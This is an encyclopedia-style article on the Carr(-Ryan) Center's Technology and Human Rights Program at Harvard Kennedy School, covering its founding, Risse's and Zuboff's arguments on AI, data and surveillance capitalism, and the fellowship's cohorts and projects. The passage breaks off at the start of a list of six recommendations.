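# The Carr Center's Technology and Human Rights Program at Harvard Kennedy School

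## How the program began and what it set out to do

The Technology and Human Rights Program is a research and fellowship program at Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard University's public policy school. Its faculty and fellows study how artificial intelligence, large-scale data collection and surveillance affect human rights. The program belongs to the School's human rights center, which opened in 1999 as the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and has been called the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights since April 2025. The philosopher Mathias Risse became director of the center in 2018 and launched the program that year. He and Shoshana Zuboff have run the fellowship together since 2024. Zuboff coined the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economic order built on taking data about people's behavior and profiting by predicting and influencing what they do. The fellowship now focuses on whether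 democracy can survive alongside such an order.

### The center and its names

The Carr Center grew out of a small Human Rights Initiative at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, another research institute of the Kennedy School. Gregory Carr, a graduate of the School who had co-founded Boston Technology and chaired the internet provider Prodigy, gave $18 million to expand the initiative. According to the Belfer Center's *Carr Endows New Center for Human Rights Policy*, no graduate of the School had made a larger gift. Carr had taken up human rights after meeting the Chinese dissident Harry Wu in 1996. Dean Joseph Nye announced the new center at the School's commencement on June 10, 1999. Harvard Magazine (1999) reported that its mandate included philosophical research on the concept of human rights.

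Samantha Power, later US ambassador to the United Nations, was the center's first executive director, and Michael Ignatieff, who later went into Canadian politics, was its first director. Much of the early work concerned genocide and military intervention. Among later directors, Sarah Sewall worked on human rights in military operations, Rory Stewart on Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Douglas Johnson on the consequences of torture, according to Risse's essay on the center's history (2025). Risse's own list of priorities began with technology, so the program fits a pattern of new directors setting new priorities. The center's fellowships also predate the program. The Harvard Crimson counted three fellows in the center's first year, eight in the second and 13 in the third.

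Many university human rights centers are in law schools and work mainly on legal questions. Risse describes a different role for a center in a policy school, where social scientists study what difference human rights have made, philosophers study what these rights are and what their limits are, and others compare the methods of human rights organizations to find out which have worked. Events and fellowships connect this research to human rights professionals.

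The center changed its name on April 11, 2025, according to Harvard Kennedy School's news list. The school said in a press release that the new name honored Vincent Ryan, a venture capitalist and former chair of the center's advisory board, who had given $10 million. The new name also dropped the word "Policy." The center held a formal celebration on November 5, 2025.

*HKS Human Rights Hub Renamed Carr-Ryan Center After $10 Million Donation*, by Spenner and Vidhun in Harvard's student newspaper, quotes Risse calling the gift "infrastructure funding". Carr's endowment had not been enough for the center's basic operation, and the center has to raise money for its initiatives independently of the University. Ryan's gift funds basic operations but no particular program, and the technology fellowships remain unfunded. On the day of the renaming, the Trump administration sent Harvard a list of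 demands that cited the center among programs that allegedly "fuel antisemitic harassment or reflect ideological capture". Three days later, the administration froze more than $2 billion in federal funding to Harvard. Risse had already rejected the claim that the center was fixated on Israel, writing that Gaza was one of its many subjects.

### The Universal Declaration and the human rights framework

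Risse and the fellows judge technology against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted on December 10, 1948. A commission under Eleanor Roosevelt had drafted its thirty articles. Risse sorts their content into protections, which are guarantees against mistreatment, from killing and torture to abuse of power in the courtroom, and provisions, which are things everyone should have the opportunity to obtain, such as social security, an adequate standard of living and work. Parts of the text apply directly to computers, though nobody drafted it with them in mind. Article 12 protects privacy, and article 19 protects the freedom to hold opinions and to seek and pass on information.

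Risse admits that the Declaration is long and often clumsy, but he defends its length. The drafters, he argues, were cataloguing what had gone wrong under the Nazis and throughout the industrial age, and also prescribing how to do better.

The Declaration is not a treaty and created no legal obligations. On the evening after the vote, Roosevelt wondered aloud whether a mere statement of rights would get governments to observe them, as Harvard Magazine recalled on the sixtieth anniversary. Human rights gained legal force later, by other routes. States wrote them into their constitutions and domestic laws and signed binding treaties, above all the two covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. They also created institutions such as the International Criminal Court. Risse stresses a more general change in international law, which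 had traditionally dealt only with states and came to deal with individuals too.

Treaties bind the states that join them, and companies cannot join. The UN Human Rights Council tried to narrow this gap in 2011 by endorsing the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which states must protect people from abuse by companies, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. The Principles are not legally binding, but advocates have applied them to technology. Taraaz, a Californian group that runs a separate fellowship with almost the same name as the Carr Center program, treats them as a guide to designing and deploying technology in *Announcing the Technology and Human Rights Fellow (NCF Alum Brie McLemore)*. The term "human rights framework" usually refers to the Declaration, the treaties that followed it, and the duties these place on states and, by later extension,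 on companies.

### The launch, November 2018 to 2019

The Declaration turned seventy in December 2018, and the Carr Center marked the anniversary with a series of events, including an October talk by the historian James Loeffler (Harvard Crimson, 2018). According to a Harvard Kennedy School article from the program's first year, the anniversary prompted Risse to ask which human rights problems the center should work on for the next seventy years. Technology was one answer, and the center also took up nonviolent social movements and the state of rights in the United States. Risse explained that technology had a particular appeal for a philosopher because it was bringing back many long-standing philosophical questions.

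By November 5, 2018, the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy was advertising for fellows on a University of North Carolina job board. Its call for applications, *Tech and Human Rights Fellowship (2019)* (2018), offered a one-year, unpaid, non-residential post within a "new Carr Center for Human Rights Policy initiative". Applicants had until December 14 to propose academic research or a more practical project. The center promised to publish the research papers and to have a panel of experts advise on the practical projects.

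The two-day conference took place between the call and the deadline. It was titled "Human Rights, Ethics, and Artificial Intelligence", with a subtitle about the challenges the Declaration would face in its next seventy years. The Carr Center organized it with two other Harvard centers, the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics and the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. In an interview about the conference, Harvard Kennedy School listed its themes as algorithms that make decisions, the trade in personal data, advances in artificial intelligence, and the possibility that these might one day redefine human rights. Risse wanted to hold it then because he thought people should not face such questions for the first time when machines already outperform them.

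Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist, gave the opening lecture on November 29, 2018, in a free public session at the Kennedy School. She spoke on algorithmic fairness, the study of what it means for an automated decision to treat people justly and how to build that standard into a machine. The abstract, in the Berkman Klein Center's *Skewed or Rescued?* (2018), describes the hope that machines that predict more accurately might overcome the limits of human decision-making, and the worry that bias enters their decisions too. Dwork proposed to use the tools of theoretical computer science to clarify and address the problem. Fairness in this sense covers only part of what the Declaration protects, since an algorithm could treat every group alike and still invade everyone's privacy.

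The center was recruiting fellows more than three weeks before Dwork spoke at the conference, so the program did not simply grow out of that event. Both came out of the same anniversary, and the conference was the program's first large public event.

Harvard Kennedy School then named the first 15 fellows in an undated announcement, published no earlier than the application deadline of December 14, 2018. The announcement calls them the 2019 fellows, and a biography for a 2019 conference already lists Reuter, one of the 15, as a fellow. Early 2019 is the most likely date, since the fellowship lasted a year and fellows had to come to Cambridge once a semester. The Carr-Ryan Center's timeline dates the program's launch to 2018, which fits the initiative and the call for applications but not the first cohort's year of work. The School announced "resident and visiting fellows", but both the call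 and the School's later article describe the fellowship as non-residential.

The initiative also had no settled name. Risse called it "Technology, Data and the Future of Life" in the announcement, but it appears as the "Technology, Artificial Intelligence, and Future of Life Initiative" in the standard description at the foot of the same text. "Technology and Human Rights" was then the title of the fellowship and later became the title of the whole program. The early names fit the breadth of the call for applications, in which the center looked ahead to changes in the human body and mind and to "the creation of sentient beings that challenge our notion of what is human".

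Others at the Kennedy School were already working on related problems. The Belfer Center's Technology and Public Purpose Project was investigating biotechnology, and Dipayan Ghosh at the Shorenstein Center, the School's center on media and politics, was publishing a collection of essays on how algorithms can discriminate. The Carr Center approached such problems in terms of rights. A right implies that somebody has a duty to honor it, so the program had to consider who had that duty.

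### The stated aims

In its November 2018 call, the center started from the principle that whoever holds power should use it to defend and extend the rights of "the most vulnerable", and said that new technologies can help or hinder this. The Carr-Ryan Center still describes the program in these terms.

On the hopeful side, it lists three uses of technology. Satellite data can show where displaced people are moving. Image recognition, which identifies what a picture contains, can help investigators gather data on abuses. Forensic technology can reconstruct a crime scene to help hold perpetrators accountable. By 2018, the center already had experience using satellite data for human rights work. In 2010 it had worked with the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative on the Satellite Sentinel Project, which monitored potential hotspots and threats to human security and reported on them publicly.

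Sushma Raman, then the center's executive director, gave further examples at a 2019 seminar, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Syrian refugees in Lebanon were buying food with electronic vouchers. Human rights advocates were working with satellite imaging companies to locate prison camps in the mountains of North Korea, build early warning systems for famine, and monitor human trafficking across borders. Raman also argued that advocacy groups that failed to adopt such tools would lose ground to the governments and corporations they opposed.

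The center's list of dangers starts with authoritarian states that use surveillance technology to monitor dissidents. It also includes deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video that appear to show real people and can destabilize public debate in democracies. Raman gave more specific cases. Chinese authorities were tracking the behavior of the Uighur population through a mobile app called the "integrated joint operations platform". Among democracies, the United States had monitored the Black Lives Matter movement, and Canada was using automated decision-making in its immigration and refugee systems. As an example of disinformation without deepfakes, Raman mentioned a falsified photograph that purported to show Rohingya refugees "invading" Myanmar.

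The center writes that technology has "equal capacity" to advance human rights work and to undermine it. It offers no measurement to support this, and the balance surely differs between technologies such as satellite imaging, which can document a prison camp, and an app that tracks a whole population. The announcement of the first fellows emphasized the benefits. In it, Raman said the fellows' research would show how technologies "can spur the human rights movement forward", and the initiative's description focused on harnessing them to secure human rights.

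The last aim is to work with companies. The center says that the human rights movement has historically focused on the state, but that artificial intelligence now makes it necessary to work with leaders from business and technology as well as government. Raman likewise urged activists to collaborate with governments and companies when needed, rather than only confront them. The advocates in the North Korean example, for instance, got their images by working with private firms. The program's first cohort included a Google researcher on trust and safety and the director of privacy at Onfido, an identity verification company.

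Collaboration is less obviously the right policy when a company's income depends on a practice that human rights advocates object to. In 2024 the center gave the fellowship the theme "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy", and the Carr-Ryan Center now tells applicants that a society can have one or the other but not both. Its description of the program still includes the older language about working with business. The two positions are compatible if the partners are companies that don't make their money from surveillance, or are willing to stop, but the center's statement of aims doesn't make that distinction.

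## The arguments about AI, data and surveillance behind the program

Risse wrote the program's first agenda in 2018, before it had any fellows. The agenda covered topics ranging from parole decisions to the rights of thinking machines. Over the next few years he concentrated on who collects data, what it reveals about people, and who should control it. Zuboff had come to the same subject by studying business, and her argument against surveillance capitalism has been the fellowship's theme since 2024.

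### Risse's agenda, from parole to thinking machines

Risse's *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sorts the challenges by when they are likely to arrive. Discriminatory algorithms are already here. Mass exclusion from work could follow within the next seventy years. Machines more intelligent than people might arrive later, or never, but Risse wants the human rights movement to start thinking about them now.

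The near-term problem comes from machine learning, which uses patterns in past data to predict what will happen next. If the past was racist or sexist, the algorithm will repeat that bias unless somebody intervenes. Risse thinks technology now affects the exercise of every right in the Universal Declaration. For instance, deepfakes and automated accounts interfere with free expression and political participation, and insurers and hospitals may discriminate by algorithm.

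One of Risse's examples is parole, where an algorithm could affect many rights at once. It would compare a prisoner with people released earlier and estimate the chance of another arrest. The prisoner's liberty is at stake (article 3 of the Declaration), and article 9 forbids arbitrary detention. Articles 2 and 7 forbid discrimination, which enters the estimate if police have made more arrests in some neighborhoods than in others for the same conduct. Using details about the prisoner's family and friends raises questions of privacy (article 12). A prisoner also can't easily contest a score that nobody can explain, which threatens the rights to a fair hearing and an effective remedy (articles 10 and 8).

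Even a carefully built tool can treat groups unequally. Suppose that in every group, police later arrest 70 percent of the prisoners a tool labels "high risk" and 20 percent of the rest. If police arrest 50 people again after release in one group of 100, the tool must have labeled 60 of the group high risk, including 18 of the 50 who were not arrested again, or 36 percent. If police arrest 30 again in another group of 100, the tool must have labeled only 20 high risk, including 6 of the 70 who were not arrested again, or about 9 percent. The label is equally reliable for both groups, but people in the first group who are not arrested again are about four times as likely to get it, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality the Declaration requires.

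Human parole boards are biased too, and Risse grants that algorithms are more consistent because they produce the same result for the same case. *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2018) also considers both opportunities and risks in assessing six uses of AI against the Declaration. Risse proposes asking the questions that companies are expected to answer under the UN Guiding Principles: what the most severe effects could be, who is most vulnerable, and how people can get a remedy. For parole, the worst outcome is that someone who would have committed no further crime stays in prison, and a remedy would require at least an explanation and an appeal to a human being.

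Risse worries that people who lose their jobs to AI could also lose their standing in society, because they would have no role in the economy. Landowners needed tenants to pay rent, and factory owners needed people to run the machines and buy the goods, but the owners of AI may not need the rest of the population at all. The privileged might give everyone else just enough to prevent a revolt. Risse concedes that every earlier wave of technology created more jobs than it destroyed, but he thinks it naive to count on this happening again without a radical overhaul of education.

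It is less certain that people who lose their work will also lose their standing, because people who earn nothing can still vote, and a state can tax the owners. Risse doubts that the political will to do so would exist, especially in the United States. He cites the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that large falls in inequality have followed only disasters such as wars and epidemics. He also faults the human rights movement for often neglecting distributive justice, the question of how a society should share what it has.

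The most speculative part of the agenda concerns machines that might themselves be entitled to protection. Risse reasons that if the mind is only a complex algorithm, people may eventually have little choice but to give some machines the same moral status as humans. If consciousness is something more, he argues, machines could still own property and be held responsible for crimes, as corporations can. In a 2019 Carnegie Council interview, *AI & Human Rights*, he drew on the philosopher James Moor, who distinguishes machines that merely act like moral agents from those that also have consciousness, intentionality or free will. In *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism* (2019), Risse considers it quite plausible that some machines will have some moral status, though perhaps less than humans.

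Such machines might also be powerful enough to ignore human rights. David Hume held that reason doesn't determine anyone's goals, so a superintelligent machine could have any goal, even filling the universe with paperclips. Immanuel Kant held that a rational being contradicts itself when it treats other rational beings as mere tools, so the machine might behave better than people. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, so Risse wants designers to build human rights into AI from the start. Some AI researchers regard that as ethical imperialism and would rather have machines learn values from people around the world.

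### Epistemic rights

Risse's later work deals with present-day data collection. Phones, cars, doorbells and websites record so much that governments and companies can know people in ways that were impossible in 1948. Risse uses "epistemic rights" to mean the rights people have as knowers and as people others know about, and he devotes several chapters of his 2023 book *Political Theory of the Digital Age* to them.

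In Risse's theory everyone has four roles, because a person can be a knower or someone others know about, alone or as part of a group. He asks what each role requires for people's welfare, autonomy, dignity and self-government.

| Role | Example | Protection in the Universal Declaration | What Risse would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual knower | Someone looking up medical advice | Freedom of thought and opinion, the right to seek information, education | More education, including digital literacy, and a right to have governments and companies act against the systematic spread of falsehoods |
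| Member of a community of knowers | Someone who helps maintain shared standards of evidence | Rights to take part in culture and share in scientific progress | A say in the design of the systems that organize data |
| Individual whom others know about | A patient with a medical file | Privacy, honor and reputation | Rights over personal data, and privacy rights that cover deepfakes |
| Member of a group whom others know through data | A driver whose insurer sets prices by watching similar drivers | None | Broadly shared control over collected data |

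Risse considers control over collected data the most important addition. A bank might learn from millions of customers that people who shop late at night tend to miss loan payments. It can then charge more to a borrower who shops late, even if that borrower has revealed almost nothing else. A right to privacy protects the borrower's own secrets, but the bank is relying on a pattern in other people's behavior. Risse argued in the Carnegie Council interview that because people produce such patterns together, they should own them collectively and democratically. He rejected ownership by individuals or companies.

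Risse places these rights in a "fourth generation" of human rights. The first three generations are civil and political rights; economic, social and cultural rights; and collective rights. If machines ever surpass people, he would add a right to exercise human intelligence at all. He hopes the machines would respect the kind of mind that made them possible, though he admits nobody can predict how they would think.

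Risse offers these proposals as a manifesto and leaves much of the legal detail open. Shared control over data could mean anything from a public trust to a stronger regulator, and each version would put duties on different institutions. The right to protection from falsehoods is also risky, because a government that decides what counts as a systematic falsehood could use that power against critics whose speech article 19 protects.

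Some human rights scholars oppose adding new rights. Kettemann and Böck (2024), in *The Rights We Have Are Always On*, call demands for new human rights misguided and argue that existing ones, interpreted in light of new technology, can soften the effects of digital change. Alondra Nelson, the architect of the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, took a similar view on a Carr-Ryan Center panel. According to Meg Foley Yoder's account for the center, Nelson said the Blueprint rested on lasting principles such as privacy and fairness and did not invent new rights for each technology. New rights might also weaken old ones, since a government could use the controversy over a recent addition to cast doubt on all of them.

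European law gives some support to these critics. Zuboff's *Caveat Usor* begins with Spain's data protection agency taking up the "right to be forgotten" of ninety Spanish citizens in 2011. Three years later, the European Union's highest court upheld such a claim against Google under existing data protection law.

Risse can reply that most of his proposals only strengthen existing rights, which is what the critics recommend. Control over collective data is the exception. The Spanish case doesn't settle whether existing rights cover it, because each claimant was defending information about one person. A critic might still derive that control from article 21 of the Declaration, the right to take part in government, and leave the details to legislatures. The case for adding one right is decent, but the case for announcing a new generation of rights is weaker.

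### Zuboff's case for abolition

Zuboff starts with how companies make money. In her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she writes that they treat human experience as "free raw material", a phrase that Current Affairs' *Putting the 'Capitalism' in 'Surveillance Capitalism'* (2021) quotes. The practice began at Google around 2002, when the company found a way to profit from surplus data from people's searches. Zuboff thinks users never knowingly agreed to most of this, and the Current Affairs essay adds that people cannot simply leave Google if they want to participate in society.

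Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, divides what followed into four stages, each making the next possible. Companies first turned human behavior into a commodity, which reduced people's privacy. They then concentrated the data, computers and experts needed to make predictions from it. This produced what she calls epistemic inequality, in which a few companies know a great deal about everyone else, who know little about them. Zuboff asks who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides, and the answer to each question is currently a handful of unelected companies.

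In the third stage, companies moved from predicting behavior to influencing it. A prediction is worth more if the seller can help make it come true, for instance by choosing what a person sees and when. Zuboff cites Donald Trump's 2016 election campaign as an example. In the fourth stage, the companies became powerful enough to overrule governments. Her example is the pandemic, when Apple and Google used their control of smartphones to set terms for public health authorities. The companies did have this power, but they used it to insist that contact-tracing apps keep their data on people's phones, a design that many privacy researchers preferred, so the case is better evidence that the companies were dominant than that they wanted more data.

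Zuboff argues that at every stage the companies took over some function of government while democracies did not intervene. Lawmakers now treat disinformation, lost privacy and polarization as separate problems, but in her account they all come from the same business. She argues that regulating these effects will fail as long as companies can profit from the extraction that causes them. She therefore wants to abolish "the secret, massive-scale extraction of the human", as she put it on the same panel as Nelson. She had already argued in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019) that surveillance capitalism is an economic creation, so democracies can outlaw it.

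In practice, abolition and regulation overlap. A law banning the secret collection of behavioral data would itself be a regulation, and legislators would have to define which kinds of collection were secret and which were massive. Zuboff mainly objects to rules that accept the extraction and try to limit the damage. She is probably right that such rules leave companies with a strong incentive to evade them. But a ban on extraction would not end disinformation, which also spreads through television and private messages.

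Zuboff's broadest claim is that surveillance capitalism has caused democracy to decline around the world. According to Yoder, she told the panel that the share of the world's population living in democracies fell from 51 percent in 2004 to 28 percent in 2024, and added, "This is causality." Yoder gives no source for the figures, but the 2024 figure matches an estimate by V-Dem, a Swedish institute that classifies political systems.

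The figures alone cannot show causation. They count people rather than countries, so a single large country can change them substantially. India has more than a sixth of the world's population, and V-Dem stopped classifying it as a democracy in its 2021 report, which alone could account for most of the 23-point fall. Much else happened in those twenty years, including a global financial crisis. A proper test would compare countries more and less exposed to data-driven platforms, and Zuboff would need to explain why democracy has survived in places like Denmark, where nearly everyone is online. Her claim is a reasonable hypothesis because she proposes a mechanism, in which platforms spread disinformation and polarize voters, but she presented it as an established fact.

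### Morozov and Doctorow

The technology writer Evgeny Morozov surveyed Zuboff's whole career in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a 2019 review for The Baffler. He objected that she attributes these companies' behavior to the special demands of surveillance capitalism, when the ordinary pursuit of profit and market power would explain it just as well. In his view, she treats data extraction as a departure from an otherwise healthy capitalism. If Morozov is right, a ban on extraction would leave the companies as powerful as before and free to exploit people in other ways.

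In *The Surveillance Business*, Lucas finds a similar optimism about business in Zuboff's earlier work with James Maxmin. In their history of capitalism, consumers' desires come first, and great entrepreneurs such as Josiah Wedgwood and Henry Ford succeed by serving them.

This is a fair criticism of Zuboff's history, but her case for a ban can still hold, since legislatures outlawed child labor without first agreeing on what was wrong with capitalism. Her 2022 paper also discusses market power more than Morozov's objection suggests, describing the companies as an oligopoly that controls most digital communication.

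The novelist and digital rights activist Cory Doctorow thinks Zuboff takes the industry's sales pitch too seriously. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), he argued that technology companies exaggerate their power to change people's minds in order to sell advertising. He sees monopoly as the main danger. A company without serious rivals can control what people find online and lobby for the laws it wants, whether or not its advertisements work. He would break up the largest companies and make it easier for users to leave them.

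Zuboff replies to such arguments that antitrust law deals only with concentrated economic power, and that ten smaller companies could still extract the same data. Doctorow is more convincing on persuasion, though, because it is very hard to tell how many votes, if any, targeted advertising changed in 2016. Zuboff's case would be stronger if she based it on privacy and unequal knowledge, because a company that can't change anyone's vote can still use what it knows to overcharge people, or give that information to the police.

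### The 2024 theme and the fusion scenario

Before the 2024/25 academic year, the Carr Center announced that it would move the program away from its "rather general orientation". It wanted to work on problems for which it had exceptional expertise, which in practice meant the subjects of Zuboff's and Risse's books. It planned to turn the program into a "Program on Surveillance Capitalism and Epistemic Agency", though not every technology fellow would have to work on those topics. The proposed name did not last, but the Carr-Ryan Center has kept the theme, which it calls a "multi-year effort". It expects to invite applications for a fourth cohort under this theme, for 2027/28.

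The center had made this plan before the US presidential election of November 2024, and the theme seemed more urgent to the program's directors after the election. In their call for the 2025/26 fellows, Risse and Zuboff described Zuboff's "fusion scenario", in which a state with authoritarian leanings merges its power with the data capabilities of the largest technology companies. In this scenario, the companies want to escape laws restricting their data collection, and the result could be a new totalitarianism. The directors wrote that these conditions were "no longer theoretical or merely possible". In an essay for the center, Zuboff argued that the leading companies had openly pledged their power over information to an "illiberal President" and, in return, wanted protection from democratic laws anywhere in the world.

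This fits Zuboff's view that surveillance capitalism and democracy are enemies, since the companies would be merging with a state that was ceasing to be democratic. But trading political support for legal protection is only an alliance. In a full fusion, the state would also use the companies' data and influence to control its own population. Zuboff's description of the aftermath of the election is much stronger evidence for an alliance than for a fusion.

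The narrower theme left out much of Risse's first agenda. The center now treats AI mainly as something that feeds surveillance capitalism and further concentrates wealth and knowledge. That description fits an advertising company but not a parole algorithm that a state runs on its own court records. Exclusion from work and the moral status of machines also fit less easily, although Risse's book covers some of this. Researchers who doubt Zuboff's conclusion may be less inclined to apply, so the program could lose some of the people best able to test that conclusion.

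In return, the fellows have a common problem to argue about and a clearer answer to who must act. Under the 2018 agenda, almost everyone had something to do, from engineers to the human rights movement. Zuboff argues that the duty falls on legislatures, which would have to outlaw a practice that some of the world's richest companies depend on.

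## The fellowship, its cohorts and their projects

Much of the program's research comes from its fellows, who spend an academic year working unpaid on their own projects. Most keep their jobs elsewhere.

### How the fellowship works

Applicants send the Carr-Ryan Center a proposal of up to three pages that explains the research problem and how the project fits the center's priorities. They also send a short writing sample and name two people who can judge their ability to finish the work. The two directors, Risse and Zuboff, look for projects that connect to their own books.

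The fellowship term runs from September 1 to June 30. Fellows meet online twice a month to discuss one another's research and come to campus once each semester. They receive a subsidy for this travel but no stipend. During longer stays, they can audit classes and lead student study groups.

The 2019 fellowships were unpaid and non-residential, as they are now, and Harvard Kennedy School expected fellows to contribute to monthly colloquiums. The main differences now are that the group meets twice as often and works on a common theme.

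### The cohorts

The program had 15 fellows in 2019, 2024–25 and 2026–27, and 17 in 2025–26. Those 17 were by far the largest group among the center's 39 fellows that year.

The fellows' professions have changed more than the number of fellows. The 2019 cohort included academics, such as Desmond Patton of Columbia University, and people from companies and advocacy groups. Fatima Alam worked at Google. Teresa Hodge ran R3 Score Technologies and studied the accuracy of criminal background checks. Jessica Dheere directed SMEX, a digital rights group in the Arab region, but most of the others worked for American or British institutions.

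The Carr Center listed nobody from a large technology company in its 2024–25 cohort. The fellows included Helena Malikova, who leads investigations work at the European Commission's competition directorate, and Victor Montori, a diabetes specialist at the Mayo Clinic. The cohort was also much more international. Linda Bonyo had founded an organization that works on AI policy in Africa, Emre Kizilkaya ran a news site in Istanbul, and Pariroo Rattan was studying how street vendors in India adopt digital payments.

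The Carr-Ryan Center's 2025–26 fellows included Nona Mamulashvili, a former member of the Georgian parliament, and several journalists, among them Jonathan Rozen of the Committee to Protect Journalists. The center lists the 2026–27 fellows by name only, so their backgrounds can't be compared in the same way. They include Evelyn Mary Aswad, Arthur Gwagwa, Nathalie Maréchal and Bonyo, who is returning for a second year.

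The shift away from industry fits the theme, since a company that depends on behavioral data has little reason to lend its staff to a program that wants to outlaw its business. But the program has lost people with inside knowledge of such companies, and its stated aims still include collaboration with business.

Less is public about the years between 2019 and 2024. The center reports having 10 to 15 virtual fellows a year before the new theme. Aarathi Krishnan was a fellow in January 2022, and three researchers from the University of Cambridge held a joint fellowship in 2022–23. Sabelo Mhlambi, a member of the first cohort, was a fellow from 2018 to 2020 according to Boston University's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, so some fellows probably stayed for more than a year.

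### Working without a stipend

The fellowship is unpaid, which favors people who have another income. Many fellows had income from employers such as the European Commission, the Mayo Clinic and the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, which had a staff member in both the 2024–25 and 2025–26 cohorts.

The part-time format lowers the cost considerably. Fellows meet online twice a month and travel twice a year, so they don't have to leave a job or pay rent in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For a lawyer in Nairobi, this may be easier to manage than a residential fellowship with a modest stipend. It is harder for freelancers and people who run small organizations, because they lose income whenever they do research, and a travel subsidy doesn't replace it. The cohorts include journalists and activists from poorer countries, so the lack of pay hasn't excluded all of them, but a list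 of fellows doesn't show how many others decided not to apply.

The lack of pay may also lead fellows who have to fit research around a job to continue projects they have already started. At least two of the projects below began before the fellowship.

### A right to explanation

Kate Vredenburgh came to the first cohort from Harvard's philosophy department. She wanted to know whether people have a right to learn why an algorithm decided against them. She argues that they do in *The Right to Explanation*, which the Journal of Political Philosophy published online in 2021.

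One of Vredenburgh's examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced to rate teachers after it set out to improve its schools in 2009. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. She compares them to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without ever learning the charge.

Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that people can reasonably accept. The interest here is what she calls "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, plan how to meet them, and get mistakes corrected. It matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid and where others hold power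 over them.

People often need more than evidence of unfair treatment to contest it. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, took personality tests, and got none of the jobs. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. An applicant without a lawyer in the family would probably not have known what a "red" score implied. Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to state the rule they used and their reasons for it, so that people can contest it, and to explain what people generally have to do to get a better result.

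The main difficulty is cost. An anonymous journal reviewer asked Vredenburgh whether explanations would be either too simple to help or too expensive to tailor to each person. She answers that a general description of the rules is usually enough, provided that people can consult experts for free. In Australia, for instance, a system for detecting welfare fraud assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly, so it sent many false debt notices to people with seasonal or insecure work. Anyone who knew this rule could see the mistake without reading any code. If an algorithm is too complex to describe, engineers can build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether it gives the same results.

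In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) objects that the explanations people want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Her objection is strongest against the simplified models. Suppose such a model matches the real algorithm's decisions for 95 of 100 loan applicants. The other five can at least notice that the stated rules don't fit their case. But the model may refuse someone among the 95 for a different reason than the real algorithm did, and that person would then try to fix the wrong thing. Checking outcomes would avoid this problem and could have exposed the Australian errors across thousands of cases. But a person with a false debt notice still needs to know how the agency calculated the debt, so outcome checks can't fully replace explanations.

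Vredenburgh's success shows that the Carr Center chose well, but it is hard to know how much the center contributed to her article, which she might have written without it. In the article she thanks audiences at Stanford, MIT, Cambridge and a Harvard philosophy workshop, but not the center. In Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), she traces her interest to European data protection law and to ordinary experiences with opaque institutions, and says that teaching ethics to computer science students in a Harvard program drew her to technology. She held a Stanford fellowship in 2019–20 and then joined the London School of Economics.

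### Ubuntu and the case for slower technology

Mhlambi joined as part of the first cohort, to study machine learning for development in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2020 the center published a more philosophical paper by him in its discussion paper series. Papers in the series carry a notice that they "have not undergone formal review and approval" and that the center publishes them to encourage feedback and debate. Mhlambi's readers therefore have to come up with the kind of objection that Vredenburgh's reviewer raised before publication.

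In *From Rationality to Relationality*, Mhlambi asks what makes someone a person. The traditional Western answer is rationality, and he argues that this answer has always gone along with denying people full personhood because of their race or sex. AI developers then modeled machines on the same ideal. Because the machines seem rational, people overlook how uncritically the machines copy discriminatory patterns in their data.

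Mhlambi's alternative is Ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, explains that, for Mhlambi, people become persons through how they treat their community, judged by the standards of social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Predictive policing fails these standards because it reduces people to data points and separates them from their community. Mhlambi made a similar charge against surveillance capitalism four years before the program adopted it as a theme. He also compared companies' search for new data with the colonial search for new markets.

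Ubuntu is in tension with the Universal Declaration, under which people keep their rights however they behave. According to Wright, someone who harms the community can lose the status of a person, though they can also regain it. A government could accuse a dissident of damaging social harmony and use that to deny them protection. Mhlambi can answer that human dignity is also one of the standards, but somebody would have to decide which standard prevails when they conflict. Ubuntu seems safer as a test of machines and institutions than as a test of who counts as a person.

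Mhlambi said in an interview reported by the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that building AI this way would often be slow, because fairness and consensus take time, and that he thought this was fine. The approach has since become common enough that Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a post on a blog about AI and law, asks whether it has become a cliché. It is unclear how much of this interest came from Mhlambi's paper. His work can't be credited to the Carr Center alone, because he also held fellowships at the Berkman Klein Center and at Stanford.

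In *Humanitarian Digital Ethics*, Krishnan (2022) argues that most guidelines for aid agencies deal with present risks, and that agencies should also ask how somebody might later use a system against people. Krishnan gives examples of what can happen when they don't. In 2021 Human Rights Watch accused the UN refugee agency of improperly collecting biometric data from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and sharing it with the government of Myanmar, the country they had fled. That August the Taliban gained access to biometric data that aid agencies had collected from Afghans.

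The Cambridge team recommended slowness outright. Ella McPherson, Sharath Srinivasan and Sebastián Lehuedé wanted to help human rights groups work with digital technology without adopting the habits of the companies that make it. Lehuedé, McPherson and Srinivasan (2023), in *Provocations for Human Rights & Technology*, make six recommendations:

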